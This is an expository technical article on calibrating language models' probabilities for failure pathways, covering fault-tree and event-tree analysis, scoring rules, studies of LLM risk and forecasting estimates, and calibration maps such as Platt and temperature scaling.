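# Calibrating language models' failure-pathway probabilities after the fact, and whether the calibration transfers between domains

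## Failure pathways, their probabilities and what calibration means

A failure pathway is a described sequence of steps that ends in a stated failure. Engineers, security analysts and project planners write failure pathways to find weak points before anything goes wrong, and many assign each step a probability so they can compare pathways. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do both. If a user asks how a hospital might lose its computer systems, a model will list several pathways and give each a probability.

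How much anyone should trust those numbers depends largely on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 10%, about 10% of them happen. Post-hoc calibration corrects probabilities after a forecaster has issued them, without changing the forecaster.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital outage can happen in three steps. An intruder gets into the hospital's network during the coming year with probability 0.30. If that happens, the intrusion spreads to the clinical systems, which hold patient records and test results, with probability 0.40. If both happen, the staff find the backups unusable with probability 0.10. These are step probabilities, meaning that each assumes the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole pathway, which is 0.012, or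 1.2%.

### Fault trees, event trees and the pre-mortem

In engineering, the practice began with fault-tree analysis. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, writes that engineers introduced it in 1961 to study a missile launch control system. The analyst starts from the overall failure, called the top event, and works backwards through its possible causes to basic events, such as a stuck valve, whose probability can be estimated from failure data. The analyst then uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. Jahanian works through a safety system with sensors, a relay and two valves. It has seven minimal cut sets and a probability of about 0.000045 of being out of action. About 95% of that probability comes from one cut set, in which both valves fail together.

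An event tree runs the other way, forward from an initiating event, and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works. The hospital pathway is one branch of such a tree. When a branch's failure probability is unknown, the University of Idaho's teaching text recommends calculating it with a fault tree.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), both methods were first tested on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant. The study's team had to put a probability on a meltdown, an accident that had never happened. In its own history, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concedes that limited data made the calculations uncertain and that the executive summary presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the work supported.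 Severe criticism led the NRC to disavow the summary. NASA had already turned away from quantitative risk analysis because an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). Both agencies later returned to the method, NASA only after the Challenger accident of 1986. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence.

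Planners have a looser technique, the pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, each member writes down reasons why, and the team pools them and repairs the plan. The evidence for it is thin. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces Klein's case to one 1989 experiment, in which people who imagined an event as certain produced about 30% more reasons for it. The experimenters did not assess the quality of those reasons, yet Klein's article reported a 30% gain in *correctly* identifying them. The best later result Collins describes is from a 2016 study of 101 programme managers and engineers, in which pre-mortem teams found more risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. *Improving Planning*, a master's thesis, compared the pre-mortem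 with a worst-case exercise and found that the pre-mortem produced more reasons in one experiment but made no significant difference in another. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people. The exercise lowered overconfidence, but participants blamed more of their imagined failures on luck and other things outside their control, and they did no more than the comparison groups to improve their results. *Adaptive Planning* (Veinott and Lehman, 2024) compares GPT-4's reasons for a plan's failure with students' reasons in a qualitative case study. All this work examines people's reasons and confidence, but it doesn't establish how likely each reason is.

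### Combining steps and pathways

Probabilities combine in two ways, which engineers draw as AND gates and OR gates. A pathway is a chain of ANDs, since every step must happen. For two events the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and for the hospital it gives 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.012. The conditional form matters. Backups might be unusable on only 2% of ordinary days, but an intruder who has reached the clinical systems may have destroyed them on the way, and the 0.10 has to describe that situation.

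Alternative pathways to the same top event combine by OR:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose the hospital could also lose its clinical systems through a faulty software update that nobody can reverse, with probability 0.020. If the two pathways are independent, the probability of an outage through at least one of them is 0.012 + 0.020 − 0.00024, or just under 0.032. Engineers often skip the subtraction and use the plain sum, 0.032, which they call the rare-event approximation. Jahanian notes that it can only overestimate. For two independent pathways with probability 0.50 each, it would give 1.00, while the correct figure is 0.75. The sum also leaves out any pathway that nobody thought to list.

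### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, give the example of a 0.7 forecast, which is calibrated only in aggregate, with about 30% of such events failing to happen. By the same logic, an outage next year would not refute the hospital's probability of 0.012, nor would a year without one confirm it.

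Forecasts can also be calibrated but useless. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a language model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is the same for every answer, so nobody can use it to tell which answers are wrong. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank events that happen above events that don't, whatever the exact probabilities are. The table shows three forecasters who each estimate the probability of an outage at each of ten hospitals, two of which have one.

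| Hospitals | Outage? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 4 | no | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 to 10 | no | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Forecaster A gives every hospital the base rate (how often the event happens in the relevant set of cases), which here is two in ten. A is calibrated but has no discrimination. B ranks the hospitals perfectly, with the two that had outages above all the others, but it is badly calibrated, because none of the eight hospitals it put at 0.60 had an outage. C is calibrated, because two of the four hospitals it put at 0.50 had outages and none of the six it put at zero did. It also separates most of the safe hospitals from the rest.

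The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower scores are better, and the score is proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) splits the average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is how much correcting the forecasts with hindsight would lower the score. Discrimination is how much lower those corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast at the base rate. Uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast, here 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16.

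| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Forecaster B | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Forecaster C | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

B has the worst score, but its probabilities are the most informative. A rule that turned 0.90 into 1 and 0.60 into 0 would bring B's score on these ten cases to zero, though ten cases are far too few to justify applying such an extreme rule to new ones. This kind of rule is called a calibration map, which is a fitted function that turns a raw probability into a corrected one. No map can improve A's score, because A always gives 0.20 and a map must return the same output each time it receives the same input.

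Some language models resemble B in this respect. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that the models it tested were systematically underconfident when they judged evidence, but their rankings were still better than chance. Platt scaling, a simple calibration map, corrected most of the underconfidence and, by construction, left the ranking unchanged. The base rate in that test was 0.5, far from the rates at which hospitals fail.

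A Brier score means little without the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) requires a useful forecast to score below the uncertainty term. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies the same test to language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, comparing each model with a base-rate forecast that ignores what the questions ask. For an event with a base rate of 0.012, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.0119 and always forecasting zero scores 0.0120, so the Brier score barely distinguishes a sensible forecast of a rare failure from one that rules the failure out.

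Log-odds make such differences visible. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 0.50, −2.20 at 0.10 and −4.41 at 0.012. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the log-odds by 0.04, whereas going from 0.01 to 0.02, which doubles the expected number of failures, raises them by 0.70. Most calibration maps use this scale, partly because any finite result converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, like C's zeros, have no finite log-odds, so an analyst must first replace them with values slightly above 0 or below 1.

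### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram groups forecasts of similar probability into bins and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Points fall below it when the event happened less often than forecast, and above it when the event happened more often. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, over 86 days in 2016. On days when a leading European weather model gave rain a probability between about 0.17 and 0.38, it rained 12.5% of the time, which puts the point well below the diagonal.

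The diagram's shape depends on the choice of bins. For another set of forecasts at Niamey, nine, ten and eleven equal bins produced drastically different diagrams. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore derive the bins from the data using isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing series of steps. The problem is worse for failure pathways because their probabilities cluster near zero. Ten equal bins would group a pathway at 0.001 with one at 0.09.

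The usual labels can be misleading here too. Researchers who study question answering call points below the diagonal overconfident, because the models were right less often than their stated confidence implied. With rare failures, the dangerous overconfidence is above the diagonal, at the left, where a forecaster might give a failure a probability of 0.01 when it happens one time in ten.

### Event probability, answer confidence and conditional rate

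The labels differ because a number between 0 and 1 can refer to quite different things. An event probability is the chance that something will happen in the future, such as a hospital losing its clinical systems before the end of next year. Once that year is over, we can check whether the event happened.

Answer confidence is the probability that a specific response is correct, as *Confidence over Time* (2026) defines it. For example, a model might read an incident file and answer, with a confidence of 0.90, that the intruder got in with a stolen password. The investigators' finding determines whether that answer is correct. For a yes-or-no forecast, answer confidence and event probability can be converted into each other, so a confidence of 0.95 in "no outage" implies a 0.05 probability of an outage. Evidence about calibration does not transfer as easily. A calibration map fitted to quiz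 questions reflects how often a model is right about things that people already know, which may have little to do with how well it judges hospital networks. Confusion also arises from work that compares a model's stated probabilities with how often each answer occurs in a body of text. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that this frequency is a different target from the probability that an event holds.

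A conditional rate is a quantity in a risk model, such as how often attackers of a given skill, once inside a network with given defences, would reach the clinical systems. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, distinguish such rates sharply from forecasts. The rate changes with the assumptions, any single attack is compatible with a wide range of rates, and nobody can look up the true value afterwards. They describe one study in which experts estimated an attacker's chance of successfully developing malware with the help of a language model of specified ability, given that the chance was 25% without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) puts questions of this kind to a language model that plays a series of cybersecurity experts.

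The steps of a failure pathway are usually conditional rates, even when time will show whether the top event occurs. The data on them also shrink quickly from one step to the next. If the hospital's numbers were exactly right, 1,000 comparable hospitals watched for a year would yield about 300 intrusions, 120 cases of spread and 12 outages. The third step's rate would therefore be estimated from only 120 cases, and most real datasets would have far fewer. For this reason Lorenz and Fritz use proxy outcomes, which are observable results that stand in for the failure of interest. Their proxies are the success rates of AI agents on published cybersecurity tests.

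### Correction and transfer

Anyone who wants to use a language model's failure probabilities needs to know whether past outcomes can correct them, and whether a correction fitted in one domain (the source) holds in another (the target). The second question matters most where failures are rare. A hospital with no recorded outages has nothing to fit a correction to, so it must borrow one from another domain, perhaps from forecasts about elections or share prices.

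No known study has followed a large set of model-written failure pathways to their outcomes, corrected the probabilities and then tested the correction in a new domain. The nearest evidence comes from event forecasting, question answering and expert-style risk estimation, and it is mixed. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found that calibration carried over between domains but discrimination did not. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that standard post-hoc corrections made calibration worse on forecasting questions from the exchange Kalshi, a source outside the main dataset.

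## How language models produce these probabilities and where they err

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the same stream of text, it proposes the failure pathways, splits them into steps and assigns each step a probability. It can make mistakes in any of these tasks, but a calibration map adjusts only the probabilities, so it cannot correct a pathway that has the wrong steps.

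### Drafting the pathways

In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024), engineers at the French electricity company EDF, asked Microsoft Copilot to draft the fault tree of a system that works as long as any two of its three components work. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's term for this kind of analysis.) Such a system fails when any two components fail, so the tree needs three pairs: A with B, A with C, and B with C. Copilot left out B with C. It added the pair when the engineers told it that a combination was missing, but when they reworded the original request, it made other mistakes, including a tree with four components and one in which the system failed only if all three components did.

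The engineers put no probabilities on these trees, but the effect of the mistakes is easy to calculate. If each component fails independently with probability 0.10, the correct tree gives the system a failure probability of 0.028. Copilot's first tree gives 0.019, and the tree in which all three components must fail gives 0.001.

Copilot was no more reliable as a reviewer. When given the faulty tree and the system description, it replied that the two matched. It found the missing pair only after the engineers added the word "any" before "two out of three components". In a footnote, Rychkov and colleagues mention later reports that newer models solved every example on the first attempt.

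Experts still write or check larger trees. For *JFTA-Bench*, a test of fault-finding, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had specialists write trees for three failure scenarios and used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draft the other 123. The trees average 140 nodes, and experts checked the logic of every draft. They then gave models a correct tree and had them locate faults by questioning a simulated user. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding all the faults in 53.76% of 3,130 cases. The conversations lasted about 41 turns, and the user was vague and sometimes corrected earlier answers. The result therefore probably reflects difficulty keeping track of the conversation more than ignorance of how things fail.

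Someone also has to decide how finely to split a pathway into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by SaferAI, recommends splitting until an expert could estimate each step, and stopping earlier if data already exist for the step as a whole. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with evidence. But splitting a step can leave out some of the ways it could happen. For example, replacing "an intruder gets into the network" with a list of stolen passwords, unpatched servers and bribed employees omits other ways in.

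### Digits, words, token probabilities and averages

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, told models to make their best guess, explain their reasoning and finish with a probability between 0 and 1. The answer draws on relevant information in the training text, such as published rates and experts' guesses, and on any reasoning the model writes out first. That reasoning may add little, since the overall results did not change when the team asked for the number alone.

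Probabilities expressed in words are less precise than numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and had them summarize each list with one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Because the probabilities were in the prompt, this tests how models word probabilities, not how well they forecast. The main score measures whether stronger terms went with higher probabilities. The team calls this calibration, though it is closer to what engineers and forecasters call discrimination. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, Qwen3-32B scored 0.78, and most of the smaller models did worse. Measured against published definitions of the terms, GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average and seven other models by 0.24 to 0.41, and all nine tended to overstate the likelihood.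 Even if a model used the terms perfectly, the scale would be too coarse for failure pathways, because it has only two terms below "unlikely" and pathways at 0.001 and 0.009 would probably get the same one.

The models were worse at describing how uncertain an estimate was. They defaulted to "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" almost regardless of the numbers, so readers may learn very little from a phrase like "moderate confidence" next to a probability.

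Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some providers let users see the highest ones. Nafar and colleagues asked for the most probable state of an event and read off the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "true" and "false". These probabilities were worse than random numbers. The question itself may explain much of this, since token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each answer, not how often the event happens. If backups fail in 30% of cases, a model that estimated this correctly should always answer "they work" when asked for the most probable state, so its token probability for that answer should be close to 1, not 0.70.

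An analyst can also ask the same question several times and average the answers, which removes the part of the error that varies between runs. If all runs share an error b and also vary around their mean with variance s², the average of n independent runs has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n.

Averaging more runs reduces the variance term, s²/n, but not the squared bias, b². Nafar and colleagues found that up to five repeats made no meaningful difference, but they had set the models to vary very little. Averaging can also add error. If four runs give a pathway 0.01 and the fifth gives 0.20, the plain average is 0.048, nearly five times the answer from most runs. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.019.

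### Filling in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which each event has a table of its probabilities, given the events that lead to it. The entries are conditional probabilities, like step probabilities, so filling in such tables is a fair test of whether models can supply them. Nafar and colleagues took 80 published networks from fields such as medicine, business and engineering, kept their structure and had eight language models fill in the tables. They asked either about one state at a time, rescaling the answers to add up to 1, or for the whole distribution at once. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

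D = Σ p(x) × log₂[p(x)/q(x)],

where p is the published probability and q is the model's. It is zero when the two match, and it grows fast when the model gives a tiny probability to something common.

Asking about one state at a time worked better for seven of the eight models. With either method, every model that answers without a long chain of reasoning beat a baseline that gives all states the same probability. The evidence was strong for GPT-4o (p < 0.01) and weak for DeepSeek-V3 (p < 0.1). Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

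Beating the uniform baseline is a low bar for failure probabilities, because the baseline gives a stuck valve a probability of 0.50, and any engineer could do better. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a model fit for safety-critical use. The models also did poorly on DustExplosion, a network that predicts explosions in industrial plants and is the kind most relevant here. The published tables are not always observed frequencies, since the collection behind the test allows tables that experts estimated or that researchers made up for demonstration. Some of the tables may also have been in the models' training data.

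The overall score is also insensitive to late steps, because it weights each row of a table by how often the situation in that row arises. In the hospital example from the previous section, an intruder reaches the clinical systems with probability 0.30 × 0.40, so the row for the backups has a weight of only 0.12. If a model gets every other step right, doubling the chance of an intrusion from 0.30 to 0.60 adds 0.27 to the divergence, while doubling the chance of unusable backups from 0.10 to 0.20 adds 0.006. Yet either mistake doubles the probability of the whole pathway. When Nafar and colleagues repeated the analysis with all rows weighted equally, however, the general trends were the same.

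The models' estimates were more useful in combination with data. The team treated each estimate as if it came from a number of imaginary cases, α, and added the real ones:

p = (αq + c)/(α + n),

where the event happened c times in n cases. If a model gives 0.10 for unusable backups and the records show one such failure in three intrusions, the result is 0.28 when α is 1 and 0.15 when α is 10. With three simulated cases per network, the combination came closer to the published tables than the data alone did with 30. It still helped at 1,000 cases, but at 10,000 the data did better alone. There was a practical gain too. On nine classification datasets with ten training cases each, adding GPT-4o's estimates raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.63 to 0.70 with one kind of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 with another.

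Much of the benefit at large sample sizes came from rare situations. If no case reaches a row, the formula returns the model's estimate unchanged, which is better than a uniform guess. But this also means that data correct the estimates mainly where cases are plentiful and leave those for the late steps of a failure pathway mostly unchanged.

A network's own confidence cannot replace this kind of check. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude propose the structure of a network for data on sleep and health. The result had lower entropy (its probabilities were less spread out) than networks from human experts or statistical methods. The team took this as a sign of greater confidence and precision, but an overconfident network would also have low entropy.

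### Simulated experts in AI risk models

In SaferAI's method, analysts first estimate the risk of an attack without AI from historical data and expert review. They then ask how the probability of each step would change if the attackers had an AI system able to solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. Answering this for one risk model can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI also tried simulating a panel with a language model. The model analyses the task, sets a plausible range, checks it for over- and underconfidence and gives an estimate. It does this once in the role of each of five cybersecurity specialists, and the analysts take the unweighted average. Because one model produces all five estimates, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

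SaferAI mostly checked the estimates for coherence. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and moved in the right direction when the attackers or the defences got stronger. Estimates based on two benchmarks of similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which is small for a step at 0.50 but would be very large for one at 0.01. The trends closely matched those in estimates from one of two groups of human experts. None of these checks compared the estimates with how often real attacks succeed.

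In their 2026 report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues also write that such estimates can be coherent and point in a plausible direction, but that nobody has yet shown them to be accurate in absolute terms, and that calibration against ground truth remains a key unresolved challenge. Human experts don't provide a firm baseline, because groups of them disagree. Using language models to estimate the dangers of language models is also circular. Jackson and colleagues do find it promising that, in recent work, model estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known values. But correlation is mainly evidence about ranking, since a model whose every probability was ten times too high would still correlate perfectly with the truth.

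### Hedging and overconfidence

Event forecasts can at least be checked against outcomes. The AIA Forecaster uses language models to forecast events. According to its developers, the models' probabilities are too close to 50%, so they apply a statistical correction. The models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* were also underconfident.

Other work finds overconfidence instead. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their own explanations, regardless of quality. On the 80 Bayesian networks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the language models where the published probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and worst where they were more even, which Nafar and colleagues read as overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the reverse pattern on the same networks, so the direction of the error depends partly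 on the model.

It also depends on what the number refers to, since a model can overstate its confidence in an explanation while hedging on future events. Even for events alone, a single distortion can look like both faults. In this invented example, every forecast is too high by the same amount on the log-odds scale (0.81):

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
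| 0.10 | 0.05 | hedging |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | too high |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | overconfidence |

An evaluator would report overconfidence if they looked mostly at events the model rated as likely, and hedging if they looked mostly at events it rated as unlikely.

Measured calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose events that a model gives a probability of 0.80 happen 90% of the time on easy topics and 70% of the time on hard ones. The model would appear perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each, underconfident on a test of only easy topics, and overconfident on a test of only hard ones.

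### Forecasts near zero

Low probabilities matter most for failure pathways. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on them from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from the prediction exchange Kalshi. Each model gets the same news sources and current market prices, and the benchmark excludes forecasts from the last three hours before an event's outcome is settled. The results cover 1,367 events, containing 72,136 yes-or-no questions, up to October 2025. The table shows five of the 23 models. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins of similar forecasts.

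| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |

All five had a lower calibration error than the market prices, though GPT-5's lead over the market in Brier score was within the margin of error. Weaker models had calibration errors of up to 0.2. Yang and colleagues also compared the reliability diagrams of the best- and worst-calibrated models. The two models were similarly calibrated in the middle of the scale, but the best, OpenAI's o3, did much better in the bins from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1.0, where it was almost always right. Both models made many forecasts in these bins, which helps explain o3's better overall scores.

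A model can be almost always right when it gives probabilities below 0.1 and still understate the risk severalfold. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.01 in 30% of its questions, and 3% of those events happen. The risk is three times the model's estimate, but the error adds only 0.006 to the ECE, and answering "no" would still have been right 97% of the time.

The questions also differed greatly from questions about failure pathways. Sport accounted for 76% of the events, although Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after reweighting the categories. The models could see market prices, whereas a hospital would have no market price to give a model when asking how likely an intruder is to reach its clinical systems.

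### What a calibration map can and cannot remove

A calibration map can remove errors of level and spread, provided they are systematic. Platt scaling, for instance, computes

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

A negative b lowers forecasts that are all too high, as in the invented example above. A value of a above 1 moves forecasts that are too close to 50% further away from it. With a = 2 and b = 0, a forecast of 0.20 becomes 0.06 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.94. The correction works only if the distortion is the same in future cases as in past ones. A map fitted to the equal mix of easy and hard topics would leave 0.80 unchanged, and the forecast would still be wrong for both kinds of topic.

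A correction that preserves the order of a model's forecasts cannot fix poor ranking. If the model gives the faulty software update a probability of 0.05 and the intrusion 0.01 when the intrusion is more likely, the corrected probabilities will still rank the update above the intrusion.

Unstable answers are a separate problem. When one run gives a pathway 0.02 and the next gives 0.10, a recalibration map turns them into two different corrected values, and only something like averaging will bring them together. Models' stability varies a good deal. GPT-5.4 chose the same verbal term every time it saw the same list of probabilities, whereas Copilot's review of the fault tree depended on one word. Yang and colleagues report that most models' calibration was robust to changes in the prompt or the way of asking, although individual forecasts can change even when calibration does not.

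Some errors occur because the model's information is missing or wrong. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 events from before the end of their training data. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was false. In the last hours before an outcome, market prices also reflected breaking news sooner than the models' forecasts did. A calibration map can adjust for such gaps only by moving forecasts toward the base rate. A model without the result of the hospital's last backup test will give unusable backups the same probability, 0.10, whether the test passed or failed, so no map can correct the two cases differently.

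## Fitting a correction to past forecasts

An analyst fits a calibration map on some past forecasts with known outcomes, tests it on others and then applies it to new forecasts. For hospital outages, the analyst could fit the map on a model's forecasts for one year, test it on the next year's and use it in the year after that. The model, the prompt and the number of runs averaged for each forecast should stay the same, because the map corrects the errors of one setup.

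### Collecting and splitting the forecasts

The model must make its forecasts without information about the outcomes. Researchers often ask a current model about past events and restrict its search to older documents, but the restriction can fail. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. When they asked a search service about a company's shares with a cut-off date in July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained later information. With another model, OpenAI's OSS-120b, such leaks affected 57% of a benchmark. Leaks make past forecasts look better than live ones would be, so a correction fitted to past forecasts may push live ones too far toward 0 or 1.

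The time at which questions about failures are settled can also bias the data. A question about whether a hospital will have an outage this year can be settled as "yes" in March, but it can't be settled as "no" until the end of December. If an analyst collects the settled questions in July, every answer will be "yes". The fitting data should therefore include only questions whose whole period has ended.

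The analyst should fit the map on earlier forecasts and test it on later ones, because it will have to work on future events. Suppose ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) hits 30 hospitals in one month. A random split would put about half of these attacks in the fitting set and half in the test set, so the map would look accurate even if nothing similar happened the following year. Testing on a later period could reveal that the map is less accurate there.

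Forecasts on the same question also need to stay together, either all in the fitting data or all in the test data. For one of their benchmarks, Alur and colleagues asked about 322 prediction markets at five dates each, which gave 1,610 forecasts but only 322 outcomes. Splitting a market's five forecasts between fitting and testing would test the correction on an outcome already used to fit it. For failure pathways, each group of forecasts kept together should include every pathway and step for the same hospital in the same year, along with any repeated runs.

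Overlap can also be less obvious. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, some experimental results that decided test questions also appeared as background evidence in training questions. Removing the affected questions changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005. The researchers note that grouping the questions by the thing being tested would have prevented the overlap in two of their three domains.

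An analyst comparing several maps needs a third part of the data to choose between them, because the best of several test scores is partly luck. Small datasets may not have enough forecasts to split three ways. One alternative is cross-fitting, in which the analyst splits the data in half, fits a map on each half and applies it to the other. Another is leave-one-out fitting, which corrects each forecast with a map fitted on all the others. Both keep a forecast's own outcome out of its correction, but in their usual form they can use later outcomes to correct earlier forecasts.

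### Extremizing, temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The simplest map multiplies the log-odds by a slope, a:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds.

Multiplying a forecast's log-odds by a slope above 1 moves the probability away from 0.50, which is called extremizing, while a slope below 1 moves it toward 0.50 and suits an overconfident forecaster. Alur and colleagues use a slope of √3, or about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. The log-odds of 0.70 are 0.85, and multiplying them by 1.73 gives 1.47, a probability of about 0.81. The same slope lowers a probability of 0.05 to about 0.006.

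| Stated probability | After a slope of 1.73 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.2 times higher |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 2.4 times lower |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 8 times lower |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 28 times lower |

A fixed slope requires no past outcomes, so it is useful when few are available. But a slope that modestly changes a probability of 0.70 will drastically change one of 0.01. A stated probability of 0 must also be replaced with a small positive number to have finite log-odds, and the corrected probability depends on which number the analyst picks. If the analyst picks 0.001, a slope of 1.73 turns it into about 1 in 155,000, which reflects that choice and not any evidence.

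Temperature scaling estimates the slope from data. As Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, describe it, the method divides a neural network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature T, before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no forecast this amounts to

new log-odds = old log-odds / T,

so a temperature of 0.58 has the same effect as a slope of 1.73. With only one number to estimate, the method can work with fairly little data. Its weakness is that 0.50 always stays at 0.50. If half of a model's forecasts are 0.50 and those events happen 31% of the time, no temperature will correct them.

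Platt scaling, which the previous section introduced, can correct them because it adds an intercept, b, to the slope, a. The usual way to choose a and b is to minimise the average log score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)],

where qᵢ is the corrected probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Any standard program for logistic regression can do this. Sinaga and Nair give a proof that the estimates approach the true slope and intercept as data accumulate. It assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the same distribution and that the true relationship has exactly this form.

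When failures are rare, the precision of a fitted correction depends more on the number of failures than on the number of forecasts. If 1,000 hospitals have 12 outages, chance alone would make that count vary by about 3.5 from one sample to another, so the overall failure rate is uncertain by about 30% even before the analyst estimates a slope. If many forecasts in the dataset fall between 0.20 and 0.80, they will largely determine the slope, which the formula then also applies at 0.01, where it may not hold.

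The formula's input also matters. John Platt designed the method for the raw scores of a different kind of classifier, and some researchers use the probability itself instead of the log-odds. With a slope of 5 and an intercept of −4, that version would turn 0.001 into 0.018 and 0.01 into 0.019, nearly erasing a tenfold difference in stated risk. The log-odds version is therefore much safer for failure probabilities.

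### Extremizing an average

There is a good argument for extremizing an average of several forecasts, even when each forecaster is well calibrated. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, explain that such averages tend to be too cautious when the forecasters have different information. Suppose two analysts both start at 0.50, and each finds independent evidence that raises the probability to 0.70. Someone with both pieces of evidence should arrive at

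(0.70 × 0.70) / (0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.84.

The average is still 0.70. But if both analysts had found the same evidence, 0.70 would be correct and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

How far this applies to repeated runs of a language model depends on how much the runs have in common. Ten runs with the same prompt and the same documents resemble one analyst thinking aloud ten times. In the AIA Forecaster, each run searches for its own evidence, so the runs may differ more, but they still share a model and its training. Alur and colleagues also show that averaging the runs' log-odds and multiplying by a slope,

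new log-odds = (a/n) × Σ log-oddsᵢ,

is the same as combining the forecasts by a geometric mean and then applying Platt scaling without an intercept.

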